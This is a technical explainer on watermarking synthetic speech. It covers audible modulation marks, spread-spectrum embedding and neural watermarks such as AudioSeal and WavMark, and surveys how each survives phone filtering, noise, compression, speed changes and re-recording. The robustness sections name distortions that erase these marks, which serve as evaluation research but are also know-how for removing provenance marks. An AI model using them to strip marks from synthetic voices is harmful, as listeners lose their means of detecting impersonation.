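In theory, mild modulation should leave speech intelligible. *Association of Auditory Steady State Responses with Perception of Temporal Modulations* recounts that listeners can recognise speech in quiet from its envelope in as few as four frequency bands. The envelope's slow fluctuations carry most of that information. The multiplier 1 + m cos(2πft) averages exactly 1 over each cycle, and a 30 Hz cycle is much shorter than a syllable, so the modulation barely changes the rise and fall of the syllables.

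The mark could still interfere with the syllables through modulation masking. According to *Evaluating the role of age on speech-in-noise perception*, researchers have proposed this masking as a critical factor in how well people understand speech in noise, because fluctuations in the noise make those in the voice harder to detect. A mark on the voice itself might do the same. Masking is weaker when the rates are far apart, so a 30 Hz mark should do little to hide syllables that come four or five times a second, but this too is a prediction.

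The closest thing to a test of Schneier and Raghavan's proposal took place years before they made it, when Lamminmäki, Parkkonen and Hari studied how the brain responds to modulated sound. *Respostas neuromagnéticas de estado estável para tons de amplitude-moduladas, fala e música* (Almeida, Carnaúba and colleagues, 2015) reviews their experiment. Eleven healthy adults with normal hearing listened to tones, speech and violin music modulated at 41.1 Hz, at depths of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They then rated the speech on a scale from 0 (noise they could not understand) to 100 (normal).

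Listeners rated the speech as less intelligible as the modulation depth increased. Almeida and colleagues do not report the size of the effect, so their review does not show whether speech at 25% depth sounded nearly normal or was already a strain to follow. The ratings also don't measure how many words listeners understood, since a person may give a harsh voice a lower score while following every word. The reviewers complain that the researchers never specified whether the speech consisted of syllables, words or sentences. But the lowest depth and the rate both fall within the proposal, and the experiment would be easy to repeat using sentences and counting the words understood.

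*Measuring auditory selective attention using frequency tagging* (Bharadwaj, Lee and Shinn-Cunningham, 2014) came closer to an objective test, although it was designed to trace the brain's response to each of two competing voices. Ten listeners heard two streams of spoken letters at once, one from the left and one from the right, with one modulated at 35 Hz and the other at 45 Hz. They had to count the "E"s in one stream while ignoring the other. To take part, each person had to count correctly in at least 15 of 20 practice trials, where guessing among the four possible answers would have given about five. All ten managed this within two attempts, so the letters remained distinguishable despite the modulation and the competing voice. The task was otherwise easy, since the only letters were A, E, I, O and U, each 400 milliseconds long. It included no short consonants, which modulation is more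 likely to obscure.

People can also understand every word and still find listening hard work. In a doctoral thesis on modified and synthetic speech, Simantiraki argues that measuring intelligibility alone is not enough, because poor-quality speech may tire listeners or make them reluctant to use it, and so also examines listening effort and preference. Researchers can estimate effort from listeners' own ratings, how much their pupils widen, or how badly they perform a second task while listening. No one appears to have done this for speech modulated at 30 to 80 Hz and a depth of 20% to 40%. One of Schneier's readers asserted that ring modulators increase "cognitive load", which is plausible but untested at these settings.

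### Which rate and depth?

On the available evidence, the best rate is around 30 Hz, the bottom of the proposed range. Listeners can detect shallower modulation at 30 Hz than at 80 Hz, the pitch of a deep voice is less likely to mask it, and it should be somewhat less unpleasant than modulation at 40 Hz. A much lower rate would reduce the roughness further, but at 20 Hz the mark would be closer in rate to the fluctuations that carry speech, and each trough would last longer and weaken more of a short consonant.

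The best depth is harder to choose. A depth of 20% at 30 Hz is about twice the smallest that people detect in noise, which is not a large margin for untrained listeners hearing real speech. Listeners would be more likely to notice a depth of 40%, but it would sound harsher. One of Schneier's readers, who reported slightly poor hearing, found the 40% sample almost too garbled to understand. A depth (m in the formula) between 20% and 30% is a reasonable starting point for tests.

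Before fine-tuning anything else, those tests should check whether listeners recognize the modulation as a mark of synthetic speech. If people who hear a voice modulated by 25% at 30 Hz keep blaming the phone line, a deeper modulation may only make them think the line is worse.

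## How does an inaudible watermark hide in speech and get read back?

Engineers have hidden inaudible watermarks in speech in three ways. The earliest watermarks add a faint pattern to the sound by fixed rules. In those from 2023 and 2024, two neural networks that are trained together choose the pattern. The newest watermarks alter the codes that speech generators turn into a waveform.

### Masking

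Watermarks in the sound itself rely on auditory masking, in which one sound makes another harder to hear. Someone who can just hear a scratching noise at 10 dB in a quiet room might not hear it beside a running vacuum cleaner until it reaches 26 dB. *Self-generated sounds of locomotion and ventilation*, a paper on the evolution of human rhythm, explains that masking is strongest when the two sounds share a frequency and weakens as their frequencies move apart. A loud sound can also hide a faint one that comes just before or just after it.

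Speech therefore hides a watermark better at some moments than at others. A vowel can mask a faint signal near its own harmonics, but a pause masks almost nothing, so a watermark of constant strength might be audible as a hiss between words. *Robust Audio Watermarking Using Perceptual Masking*, by Swanson, Zhu and colleagues, deals with this by cutting the audio into short segments and shaping a noise-like sequence to fit what each segment can mask.

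Audio codecs such as MP3 also exploit masking. They split a sound into small pieces of time and frequency and use a masking model to save bits, according to *Auditory Time-Frequency Masking for Spectrally and Temporally Maximally-Compact Stimuli*. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's advised watermark designers to borrow the same models, which means hiding the watermark in the inaudible detail that codecs try to discard. Watermarks can survive compression because real codecs keep more of that detail than they need to.

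### Adding a secret pattern and summing

Spread-spectrum watermarking, which engineers developed largely to protect music from copying, spreads a faint pattern over thousands of values. Tai and Mansour, in *Audio Watermarking over the Air with Modulated Self-Correlation*, give the general form:

y = x + ηw

Here x is the original sound as a list of numbers, w is the secret pattern and η is its strength. In the simplest version, each element of w is +1 or −1. A random number generator produces w from a secret key, so a detector with the same key can produce it again.

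To look for the watermark, the detector multiplies each value of the recording by the matching element of the pattern and adds up the products:

ρ = Σ yᵢwᵢ = Σ xᵢwᵢ + ηN

N is the number of values. The pattern's signs are unrelated to the speech, so the products xᵢwᵢ are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel. Each pattern value multiplied by itself is +1, so the watermark contributes η to every term. The detector flags the recording if ρ exceeds a threshold.

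Suppose the speech values are independent, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 1, and the pattern has a strength of 0.05. The watermark then has 1/400 of the speech's power, which puts it 26 dB below the speech.

| Values summed (N) | Watermark's contribution (0.05N) | Typical contribution of the speech (√N) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

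After 100 values, the speech's contribution is still larger than the watermark's and hides it. After 10,000 values, or about 0.6 seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second, the watermark's contribution is five times as large as the speech's. A threshold of 250 would then falsely flag about 0.6% of unmarked clips and miss about 0.6% of marked ones. With 40,000 values and a threshold of 1,000, each error rate falls to about one in 3.5 million.

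Detection is harder in real speech because neighbouring values resemble each other and a few loud ones can dominate the sum. Kirovski and Malvar (2003), in *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*, filter out the large, smooth variations in the spectrum before correlating, which cuts the variance of the signal almost fourfold. Without that step, their detector would need to sum almost four times as many values.

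The embedder can also apply the pattern to the spectrum instead of the waveform. It divides the recording into short blocks, measures the strength of each frequency, and raises or lowers the strengths between 200 Hz and 2 kHz by a fixed amount, typically 0.5 to 2.5 dB. Because the change is in decibels, it is larger where the sound is louder. At one setting in that range, trained listeners could not reliably distinguish marked from unmarked music. If a block contains a quiet stretch, the change becomes audible there because it spreads across the whole block. The embedder identifies such blocks and can leave them unmarked.

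The detector also must align its copy of the pattern with the recording. If the copy is off by one element, the detector multiplies unrelated signs and the watermark's contribution averages out to zero. Speeding up or slowing down a recording causes this misalignment. Kirovski and Malvar repeat each element across neighbouring blocks and frequencies, so that the signs still match when the copy is slightly misaligned, and their detector tries 105 combinations of time and pitch scaling.

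Tai and Mansour, of Amazon, wanted a watermark that a microphone could pick up across a room. Echoes can reverse the sign of some frequencies, which ruins a comparison with the original pattern. Their embedder therefore repeats the pattern in successive blocks, and their detector compares the blocks with one another. The room reverses the same frequencies in each block, so the product of two blocks stays positive. But speech and music also resemble themselves from one block to the next, which the detector could mistake for a watermark. To prevent this, the embedder flips the sign of the pattern in randomly chosen blocks and the detector undoes the flips, so the watermark adds up and the resemblance mostly cancels. Ten expert listeners could not tell the marked audio from the original.

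Two other methods from the same period are echo hiding and patchwork. Echo hiding adds a faint copy of the sound after a very short delay, and the length of the delay encodes the message. Patchwork methods raise one secret set of frequency values, lower another, and detect the watermark from the difference between their averages.

### Two networks that train together

With spread spectrum, an engineer decides where the pattern goes and how the detector handles damage. Two neural networks can instead learn both from examples if they are trained together, one to add the watermark and the other to detect it.

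The best-known pair of watermark generator and detector is Meta's AudioSeal, which San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) describe in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*. The generator takes in speech and produces a watermark, a second waveform of the same length, which it adds to the speech. The detector takes any recording and outputs, for each of the 16,000 samples in a second, the probability that the sample carries the watermark. The researchers trained both networks on 4,500 hours of speech, one second at a time.

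In each training round, the generator marks a clip. The training program then picks several short stretches and usually replaces them with the original unmarked speech, silence or someone else's voice. This gives the detector examples in which only part of a clip carries the watermark. Next, the program distorts the clip, for instance by filtering it, adding noise or an echo, changing its speed or compressing it. It more often picks the distortions that the detector handles worst.

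The training program scores the result with several losses, numbers that it tries to make as small as possible. The localisation loss measures the detector's mistakes at each sample. If y is 1 for a marked sample and 0 for an unmarked one, and p is the detector's probability, the loss for that sample is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the detector gives a marked sample a 0.9 probability of being marked, the loss for that sample is about 0.1. If it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. The program averages the loss over all the samples in the clip.

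Another loss penalises audible watermarks, using masking. The program divides both the speech and the watermark into frequency bands and short time windows, then subtracts the loudness of the speech from that of the watermark in each band and window. A lower result means the speech covers the watermark better. The loss is an average of these differences, weighted almost entirely towards the windows where the watermark stands out most. Training therefore concentrates on those windows instead of making inaudible stretches even quieter. A further network learns to tell marked speech from unmarked, and its success adds to the generator's penalty.

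This favours putting the watermark at the frequencies where the voice is strong. The watermark can then be quite powerful. Relative to the speech, AudioSeal's watermark has about 17 times as much energy as that of its main rival, WavMark, yet San Roman and colleagues found that listeners rated speech marked with AudioSeal somewhat higher.

The detector averages its probabilities over the whole clip and by default flags the clip as synthetic if the average is above 0.5. AudioSeal can also carry a message that identifies the model or version that made the speech. San Roman and colleagues trained it with a 16-bit message, shorter than the 32 bits that Serra and colleagues report. The detector has separate outputs for the message, so it can still detect the watermark when the bits are unreadable.

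WavMark, from Microsoft and Renmin University, puts the message first. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *WavMark*, hide 32 bits in each second of audio with an invertible network, one whose steps a computer can run backwards. The embedder spreads the message out until it has the same shape as the spectrogram of the speech. It then passes both through a stack of blocks, in which the message alters the audio and the altered audio alters the message. A single step looks like this:

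new audio = old audio + φ(message)

Subtracting φ(message) undoes the addition, whatever function φ is. The decoder runs the same blocks in reverse with the same parameters. It does not receive the message half of the embedder's output, so it uses random numbers in place of that half, and the network is trained to recover the bits despite the substitution.

WavMark's detector looks for a fixed pattern in some of the watermark's 32 bits, because it has no separate output for "marked" or "unmarked". It decodes the recording at steps of a twentieth of a second until the pattern appears, so on unmarked audio it has to try every position. San Roman and colleagues found that this full search took 1.7 seconds per clip on average, for clips of one to ten seconds, against about 3 milliseconds for AudioSeal. The difference matters to a platform that scans mostly unmarked uploads.

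A fixed pattern also makes the false positive rate hard to predict. Even if each decoded bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1, a 10-bit pattern would match by accident once in 1,024 tries, and a ten-second clip has about 180 positions where it could match. San Roman and colleagues found that on 10,000 genuine recordings the decoder's outputs centred on 0.38 instead of 0.5, so it returned zeros too often for that calculation to hold.

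AudioSeal and WavMark have since become the standard comparisons for new watermark designs. Both are post-hoc watermarks, which a company can add to any finished recording, whatever software produced it.

### Marks below the waveform

A neural audio codec is a trained network that compresses sound far more than MP3 does. Its encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors called latents. A quantiser replaces each latent with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and the number of that entry is called a token. In residual vector quantisation, the first codebook roughly approximates each latent, the second encodes the remaining error, and so on through several layers. A decoder then builds a new waveform from the quantised latents. Many speech generators work with such tokens and use a codec's decoder to turn them into a waveform.

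A neural codec re-synthesizes a marked recording by encoding it as a description and building a new waveform from that description. This may remove watermarks like AudioSeal, because the description may not include them. A watermark that alters the description itself should be more likely to survive.

Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, tested the idea with a deliberately simple design called DeltaMark. It uses EnCodec, an existing neural codec, without changing it:

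marked speech = D(E(x) + Δz)

An encoder converts the speech into latents (numerical representations), a small network adds a slight change to them, and a decoder converts the result back into a waveform. The small network computes the change from a 16-bit message alone, so the same message produces the same change in every recording. Another network recovers the bits from the finished waveform.

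To see why such a watermark might last, Brulec and colleagues passed marked speech through EnCodec again and measured how much of Δz came back in its original direction. At 24 kilobits a second, 46% of the trained change returned, against 24% of a random change of the same size. Shuffling the trained change among the 128 channels of the latents cut the figure to 25%, while shuffling it in time cut it only to 42%. Training had evidently placed the change in channels that the codec preserves. This supports the argument for depth, though a random change to the latents benefits much less from it.

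*NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) spreads a 16-bit message through all eight quantiser layers of another codec, SpeechTokenizer. Of two earlier designs, TraceableSpeech adds its message after the codec has combined the layers, and VoiceMark does not change the first layer, which mainly carries the words. NeuMark's embedder computes a separate change for each layer, adds the layers together and decodes the sum. Its extractor runs the recording through SpeechTokenizer's encoder again and estimates the message and the probability that each fiftieth of a second contains a watermark.

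DiscreteWM changes the tokens themselves. In *Speech Watermarking with Discrete Intermediate Representations* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an even token number stands for a 0 and an odd one for a 1. If a frame of speech has token 6 and the message requires a 1, the embedder swaps it for an odd-numbered token. The wrong odd token could put a burst of speech into a silence, so a second network predicts which ones would sound plausible at that point. The embedder picks the most likely one, and a decoder rebuilds the altered frames. One network in the detector locates the rebuilt frames, and another determines whether each token was odd or even.

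Each altered frame carries one bit, so the user can choose the message length without any retraining. Speech at 24,000 samples a second has 300 frames a second, and the system alters at most half of them, so it can carry up to 150 bits a second.

All these designs start from an existing recording. A speech generator that chooses tokens one after another offers an earlier opportunity, a generation-time watermark, which steers the choice as the model makes it. Milis, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Tokens*, adapt a method that researchers developed for text. Before each choice, a secret function of the preceding tokens splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the program makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The detector converts the recording back into tokens and counts the green ones:

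z = (G − γN) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)N)

G is the number of green tokens, N is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If half the vocabulary is green, 400 unmarked tokens should include about 200 green ones, with a standard deviation of 10. If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, the detector counts about 280, so z is 8. As with spread spectrum, each token provides only weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over many tokens.

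A text detector can read the exact tokens the model chose, but a speech detector has to recover them from the sound, and a codec often returns a different token from the one that went in. If a token comes back unchanged with probability r, and the lists depend on the h tokens before it, the watermark's expected z is multiplied by rʰ⁺¹. With r = 0.5 and h = 1, the expected score of 8 falls to 2, which unmarked speech exceeds by chance about 2% of the time.

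However, the codec tends to confuse a token with a few similar ones. Milis and colleagues pass a collection of recordings through the codec twice, count the confusions, and group tokens that often replace each other into clusters. They then colour whole clusters green or red, so a swap within a cluster doesn't change the colour. If the cluster survives with probability 0.8, the expected score in the example is about 5, which would occur by chance less than once in a million clips. The method requires no further training of either the codec or the speech model. Brulec and colleagues mention that other researchers watermark the recordings used to train an audio generator.

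### Who uses them?

Speech carries a generation-time watermark only if the company running the generator adds one, and a published design does not show that any company uses it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025), a thesis by one of AudioSeal's developers, names Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies reviving watermarking. This is evidence of interest, but it does not show which of their voice products carry a watermark today, or of what design. San Roman and colleagues call AudioSeal ready to deploy in voice services, but that describes the software, not whether any service uses it. An outsider can confirm whether a product's speech is watermarked only if the company releases its detector.

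### Inaudible, robust or informative

Ji and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between inaudibility, robustness and message length. The spread-spectrum example shows why these goals conflict. With 10,000 values and a strength of 0.05, the watermark contributed five times as much as the speech to the detector's sum, which is ample for a yes-or-no answer. To send 16 bits, the embedder could give each bit 625 values and add the pattern for a 1 or subtract it for a 0. The watermark would then contribute about 31 to each sum and the speech typically 25, so the detector would misread about one bit in ten even on an undamaged recording. Restoring the fivefold margin would take a clip 16 times as long or a pattern four times as strong, which would be only 14 dB below the speech.

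Better placement can ease the trade-off. In *Robust spread spectrum speech watermarking using linear prediction and deep spectral shaping*, Looney and Gaubitch weaken the pattern at the peaks of the speech spectrum, where changes harm the sound most, and strengthen it elsewhere. They measured quality with PESQ, a program that predicts how people would rate speech, on a scale that ends at about 4.5. At the same PESQ score of 4.4, with moderate noise and a reduced sampling rate, the detector's equal error rate fell from 5.5% to 1.7%.

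The most useful evidence on whether trained watermarks are inaudible is a listening test by San Roman and colleagues. At least 20 people rated the quality of each of 100 ten-second clips from 0 to 100, with the original available for comparison. Unmarked speech averaged 80.5, speech marked with AudioSeal 77.1, and speech marked with WavMark 71.5. The margins of error were about 6 points for AudioSeal and 7 for WavMark, so AudioSeal's slightly lower score may be due to chance. But quality ratings don't quite test inaudibility, because a listener can rate two clips equally and still tell which one was altered.

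The DeltaMark and NeuMark tests used PESQ and similar programs to compare the marked speech with the original recording. Every watermark in both tests carried 16 bits.

| Watermark | PESQ, Brulec and colleagues | PESQ, Wu, Huang and Toda |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 4.48 | 4.43 |
| WavMark | 4.26 | 4.23 |
| DeltaMark | 3.32 | not tested |
| NeuMark | not tested | 2.50 |

The deeper watermarks score much worse, but the codec causes much of the loss. Speech passed through EnCodec's encoder and decoder without a watermark scores 3.89. NeuMark scores 4.36 when compared with its own codec's unmarked output. Wu, Huang and Toda trained a second version of NeuMark to match the original recording. It was slightly more robust, but its score against the codec's unmarked output dropped to 3.35 because its embedder makes larger changes to compensate for the codec's errors while adding the watermark.

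These losses matter most when someone marks a finished recording. Speech from a generator that uses a codec's decoder already has the codec's losses, so adding the watermark just before the decoder should reduce quality only by the watermark's own effect. This is still a prediction for NeuMark, whose developers leave a full speech generator to future work. The results for Moshi, a conversational speech model that Milis and colleagues marked during generation, are consistent with it. In one of their tests, software that predicts listeners' ratings scored Moshi's speech 3.53 out of 5 with the watermark and 3.54 without it.

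## What do filtering, compression and re-recording do to each kind of mark?

Wen and colleagues tested nine inaudible watermarks with public code on two collections of speech and one of singing. They applied 22 kinds of distortion, in 109 settings, and no watermark survived every distortion. But the distortions included deliberate attacks with voice-conversion software, so a watermark that failed the test can still survive an ordinary phone call.

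The best-known watermarks now survive most ordinary processing. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested AudioSeal and WavMark on 1,000 clips of read English lasting up to ten seconds, at a false positive rate of 1%. AudioSeal's detector found the watermark in at least 99.9% of clips after every conventional codec, filter and background noise tested. Several neural codecs almost erased the watermark, and the only other weak result was 81.7% detection in echoing rooms. WavMark did about as well, but Juvela gave its detector the position of each one-second watermark, which a detector would have to search for in practice.

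The results below for the modulation mark are predictions calculated from its formula. Unless stated otherwise, they assume a rate of 30 Hz and a depth of 25%.

### Telephone filtering

A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, which removes the lowest harmonics of most voices and much of the hiss of an "s". Any part of a watermark outside that range disappears too. Wen and colleagues found that most of the nine watermarks they tested withstood the loss of low frequencies, but many, though not AudioSeal, became nearly unreadable without the high frequencies, where much of their pattern lay.

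Whether AudioSeal's mark survives depends on the version, though. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) converted 46 marked clips to the telephone rate of 8,000 samples a second and back, which removes everything above 4,000 Hz. AudioSeal's standard model kept 99.9% of its message bits, while its streaming model kept 50.5%, no better than guessing. This is a problem for phone calls, where live voice agents are likely to use a streaming model.

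AudioSeal is harder to detect after a filter removes the low frequencies, because its designers trained it to hide beneath the strongest parts of the voice. In *Limitations of watermarking AI-generated speech using AudioSeal*, Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues (2025) take its resilience to ordinary channels as already shown and look for its limits. They removed everything below 1,500 Hz from 1,600 marked and 1,600 unmarked clips, after which no threshold could separate the two groups better than chance. They explain that WavMark resists this kind of filter better because it hides its message at high frequencies. A phone line's low-frequency cutoff is far below 1,500 Hz, though, and Juvela's detector found AudioSeal in every clip after a 500 Hz cutoff.

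The modulation mark should pass through a phone line almost unchanged, because it affects every harmonic of the voice. A 120 Hz voice has 26 harmonics in the telephone band, from 360 to 3,360 Hz, and each has sidebands 30 Hz above and below it. The filter raises or lowers a harmonic and its sidebands by nearly the same amount, so the modulation depth stays at about 25%. Only a filter whose response changes sharply within 60 Hz would alter the depth, mainly for the harmonic at the filter's edge.

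### Noise and noise suppression

Whether noise hides a watermark depends partly on the watermark's strength. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured AudioSeal's watermark at about 27 dB below the original sound and WavMark's at about 36 dB below. White noise (noise that is equally strong at all frequencies) at 20 dB below the speech is therefore about five times as powerful as AudioSeal's watermark and about 40 times as powerful as WavMark's. But *LambdaMark* (2026) reports that its own watermark was still detectable in every clip with noise at that level, with 97.5% of the message bits correct.

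When recorded everyday background noise was added to the clips, Juvela's detector found AudioSeal in 99.9% of them and WavMark in 98.3%. Everyday noise is often concentrated at low frequencies, so it may mask less of the watermark than white noise would.

Whether a detector finds a mark in noisy audio can depend as much on its threshold as on the noise. When Faziludeen and colleagues added fairly strong white noise, AudioSeal's average detection score fell to 0.143. With an average that low, no more than 29% of the marked clips can have scored 0.5 or higher, so the detector would have missed at least 71% of them at its default threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.003 let it find 90% of the marked clips, with a false positive rate of 3.6%. The noise had also ruined the sound, which scored 1.07 on PESQ, close to the bottom of the scale.

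Phones and call apps also remove noise, and may remove a faint watermark with it. Faziludeen and colleagues ran marked speech through a conventional noise suppressor, and AudioSeal's average score fell to 0.47 while the speech still sounded good (PESQ 3.98). Many marked clips would therefore go undetected at the default threshold, but a threshold of 0.147 separated marked from unmarked clips perfectly. A company that expects its audio to pass through calls should choose the threshold using recordings of calls, not clean files.

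Steady noise weakens the modulation mark by filling in the quiet part of each cycle. If the speech has power S and the noise has power N, the depth is multiplied by roughly S ÷ (S + N). Noise 10 dB below the speech reduces a depth of 25% to about 23%, and noise as strong as the speech reduces it to about 12.5%. That is close to the 10% that attentive listeners can just detect in laboratory noise, but noise this strong would also make the words hard to follow.

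A noise suppressor should leave the modulation intact, because it turns down the audio when the speech is close in level to the background noise, and the mark's troughs are only 2.5 dB below the voice's normal level. If the suppressor responds to the troughs at all, it will probably make them slightly deeper.

### Compression

In Juvela's test, the detector found both AudioSeal and WavMark in every clip after MP3 or Opus compression at 32 kilobits a second, a low rate for MP3. WavMark's worst result with a conventional codec was 83%, with Vorbis at a low quality setting.

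This robustness comes largely from training. Juvela also built a new watermark and trained one version without distortions. The detector found it in 98.9% of clips after MP3 compression at 64 kilobits a second, but in only 40.6% at 32. Another version, trained with two neural codecs but not MP3, was detected in 87.2% of clips at 32 kilobits a second.

A clip that people share may be compressed many times. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) compressed marked speech from three speech generators eight times. AudioSeal was still detectable in every clip after eight passes through MP3 or AAC at 64 kilobits a second. After eight passes through Opus at 24 kilobits a second, AudioSeal's detection rate fell to between 69% and 80%, depending on the generator, and WavMark's fell to about 1%. This is a realistic weakness because Opus is common in messaging and internet calls, though few clips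 will go through it eight times.

Developers have also designed watermarks for calls. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) reports that its mark survives high-fidelity call codecs but heavier compression can weaken it substantially. At its weakest setting, *CallShield* (2026) recovers more than 91% of its bits under most distortions. If each bit has a 91% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a 16-bit message arrives intact only about 22% of the time, so a call watermark would need repetition or error correction to carry a message that long reliably.

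The modulation mark should survive MP3 compression. At 44,100 samples a second, MP3 normally divides sound into frequency slots about 38 Hz wide. The sidebands are only 30 Hz from their harmonic, so the codec can't easily discard them and keep the harmonic.

Speech codecs for phone calls are a harder case. Many of them describe the voice partly through a gain, a number that sets how loud each short block of speech should be. A codec that sends a gain every 20 milliseconds, or 50 a second, can represent fluctuations only up to 25 Hz. A 30 Hz fluctuation would come out mostly as a 20 Hz one, for the same reason that a fast wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly backwards. A codec that sends a gain every 5 milliseconds can represent fluctuations up to 100 Hz, which covers the proposed range of 30 to 80 Hz.

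Even then, some of the modulation is lost. If each gain is the average level over a block of length T, averaging multiplies the depth at rate f by

sin(πfT) ÷ (πfT)

The gain is held steady until the next block, and this smooths the fluctuation a second time. The table shows how much of a 25% modulation depth remains if only the gain carries the modulation.

| Modulation rate | Gain every 5 ms | Gain every 20 ms |
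|---|---|---|
| 30 Hz | 23% | 10% at 20 Hz, 6% at 30 Hz |
| 50 Hz | 20% | none |
| 80 Hz | 14% | 4% at 20 Hz, 1% at 80 Hz |

At 50 Hz, exactly one cycle fits into each 20-millisecond block, so every block has the same average level and the mark disappears. This is a second reason to avoid 50 Hz, which may also sound like a bad connection.

Common speech codecs are closer to the 5-millisecond case. AMR, long a standard codec for mobile calls, divides each 20-millisecond block into four parts, each with its own gain. The part of Opus designed for speech does the same. Both encode some of the waveform's detail within each part, which should preserve more of the modulation than the table suggests. A 30 Hz mark should therefore survive an ordinary mobile call nearly intact, while an 80 Hz mark could lose up to two-fifths of its depth.

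### Volume and automatic gain control

Turning the volume up or down multiplies the speech and the mark by the same number, so the modulation depth doesn't change. Inaudible watermarks can also tolerate moderate volume changes. *LambdaMark* reports that its watermark was detectable in every clip at half and at double the volume, with 99.7% of the bits correct. A much larger change could do more harm, because a neural detector may be sensitive to the amplitude of its input. Bringing every clip to a standard loudness before detection should prevent most of that harm.

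Automatic gain control, which keeps turning the volume up and down to hold speech at a steady level, is potentially more dangerous to the modulation mark because steadying the level is its purpose. What matters is how fast it reacts. Suppose it smooths its measurement of the level with a time constant τ and tries to cancel every change it measures. The share of the modulation that survives is then

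2πfτ ÷ √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

An automatic gain control with a time constant of 100 milliseconds preserves 99.9% of a 30 Hz modulation, because it reacts too slowly to follow each cycle. With 5 milliseconds, 69% survives, and with 1 millisecond only 19%. Voice systems mostly use slow controls, since very fast ones distort speech. Many also lower the volume quickly but raise it slowly. Such a control can't raise the volume much during a trough that lasts a sixtieth of a second, so its gain stays nearly constant and the mark survives.

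An inaudible watermark should also tolerate slow changes in gain, since they barely alter the fine pattern used to detect it. This too is a prediction, because halving or doubling a clip's volume doesn't test a gain that keeps changing.

### Speed and pitch

Many watermarks are vulnerable to changes in a recording's speed or pitch, which put the pattern out of line with the detector's copy. Wen and colleagues found that a pitch shift small enough to preserve high sound quality left all nine watermarks with fewer than 60% of their bits correct, little better than guessing. Changing the length of the clip without changing its pitch defeated six of the nine, including AudioSeal. The other three, WavMark, Timbre and Patchwork, kept more than 80% of their bits. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the pattern repeating throughout the clip.

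A single operation of this kind can largely determine a watermark's average score. Serra and colleagues use Audiowmark, an open-source program, to show how fragile traditional watermarks are. Its bit error rate rose from around 3% to about 14% under common modifications. Chen and colleagues measured these rates on 80 recordings after cutting up to a second from the start of each.

| Modification | Audiowmark's bit error rate |
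|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| MP3 at 64 kilobits a second | 4.7% |
| Echo | 5.4% |
| Random noise | 7.0% |
| Resampling | 18.8% |
| 10% change in speed | 49.4% |

The change in speed desynchronized Audiowmark's detector, so its output was no better than chance. Chen and colleagues' average error of 14.1% matches their individual results only if resampling and speed change each count twice, presumably because each had two settings. Without the speed changes, the average would be below 8%. Audiowmark therefore survives compression much better than the usual summary suggests. WavMark's average error was only 0.5%, but Chen and colleagues had trained it on the same ten distortions they used in the test.

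Some newer designs may be more robust. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) reports improvements over earlier watermarks under changes of pitch and speed. But its watermark reduces sound quality more than AudioSeal does, with a PESQ score of 3.03 against 4.37.

The modulation mark has an advantage here because it has no complicated pattern to disrupt. Playing a recording 10% faster raises every frequency by 10%, so the modulation rate goes from 30 to 33 Hz, but the depth stays the same. A detector that checks only 30 Hz would miss the modulation. Checking every whole number from 27 to 33 Hz finds it after speed changes of up to 10% in either direction, but produces about seven times as many false positives.

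The effect of software that changes a clip's length without changing its pitch is harder to predict, because the software cuts the sound into short overlapping pieces and rearranges them. If the pieces are too short to separate a harmonic from its sidebands, the modulation slows down or speeds up with the speech, but if they are long enough, the sidebands keep their distance from the harmonic and the rate stays at 30 Hz. At lengths in between, the mark may lose its single sharp rate and become harder for software to find, though listeners would probably still hear a flutter. Shifting the pitch up or down by a semitone, about 6%, should leave the rate between 28 and 32 Hz, with the same risk of blurring.

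Many apps let people speed up voice messages. If the sister plays hers at 1.5 times normal speed, she may hear the 30 Hz mark at up to 45 Hz, close to the click rate that listeners found most unpleasant. Faster playback wouldn't affect a detector that reads the file itself.

### From loudspeaker to microphone

Re-recording combines several kinds of damage. The loudspeaker and microphone each strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, the room adds noise, and the sound reaches the microphone both directly and as thousands of reflections from the walls.

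Wen and colleagues played marked clips through a laptop's speaker and recorded them on a laptop at three distances. At half a metre, most of the watermarks, including AudioSeal's, returned nearly random bits, but WavMark and Timbre remained readable. Only Timbre was readable at 2.5 metres, and none were at 5 metres. Changing the microphone or speaker made little difference. They used only five clips for each watermark, so small differences in score are not meaningful. With five 16-bit messages, or 80 bits in total, guessing would usually get between about 39% and 61% of the bits right.

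Juvela's 81.7% for AudioSeal in echoing rooms looks much better than Wen and colleagues' result, but the two tests measured different things. Juvela simulated only the echo and tested whether the detector could find a watermark. Wen and colleagues also had real noise and equipment, and they tried to read the watermark's message, which can fail even when the watermark is detectable. Designers can also build a watermark to be picked up by microphones across a room, as Tai and Mansour did.

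Echo is probably the most damaging ordinary operation for the modulation mark as well, because reflections of loud moments arrive during quiet ones. Suppose the reflected sound takes T seconds to fade by 60 dB. Its power then falls as e^(−13.8t/T), and averaging a fluctuation over that decay multiplies its depth by

1 ÷ √(1 + (2πfT ÷ 13.8)²)

For a 30 Hz mark in a living room where T is half a second, this is about 0.15. The direct sound keeps its full modulation, so the result depends on how much of the sound arrives directly. In such a room, direct and reflected sound are about equally strong half a metre from a small loudspeaker, and reflections dominate farther away.

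| Distance from loudspeaker | Predicted depth of a 25% mark at 30 Hz |
|---|---|
| 20 cm | 22% |
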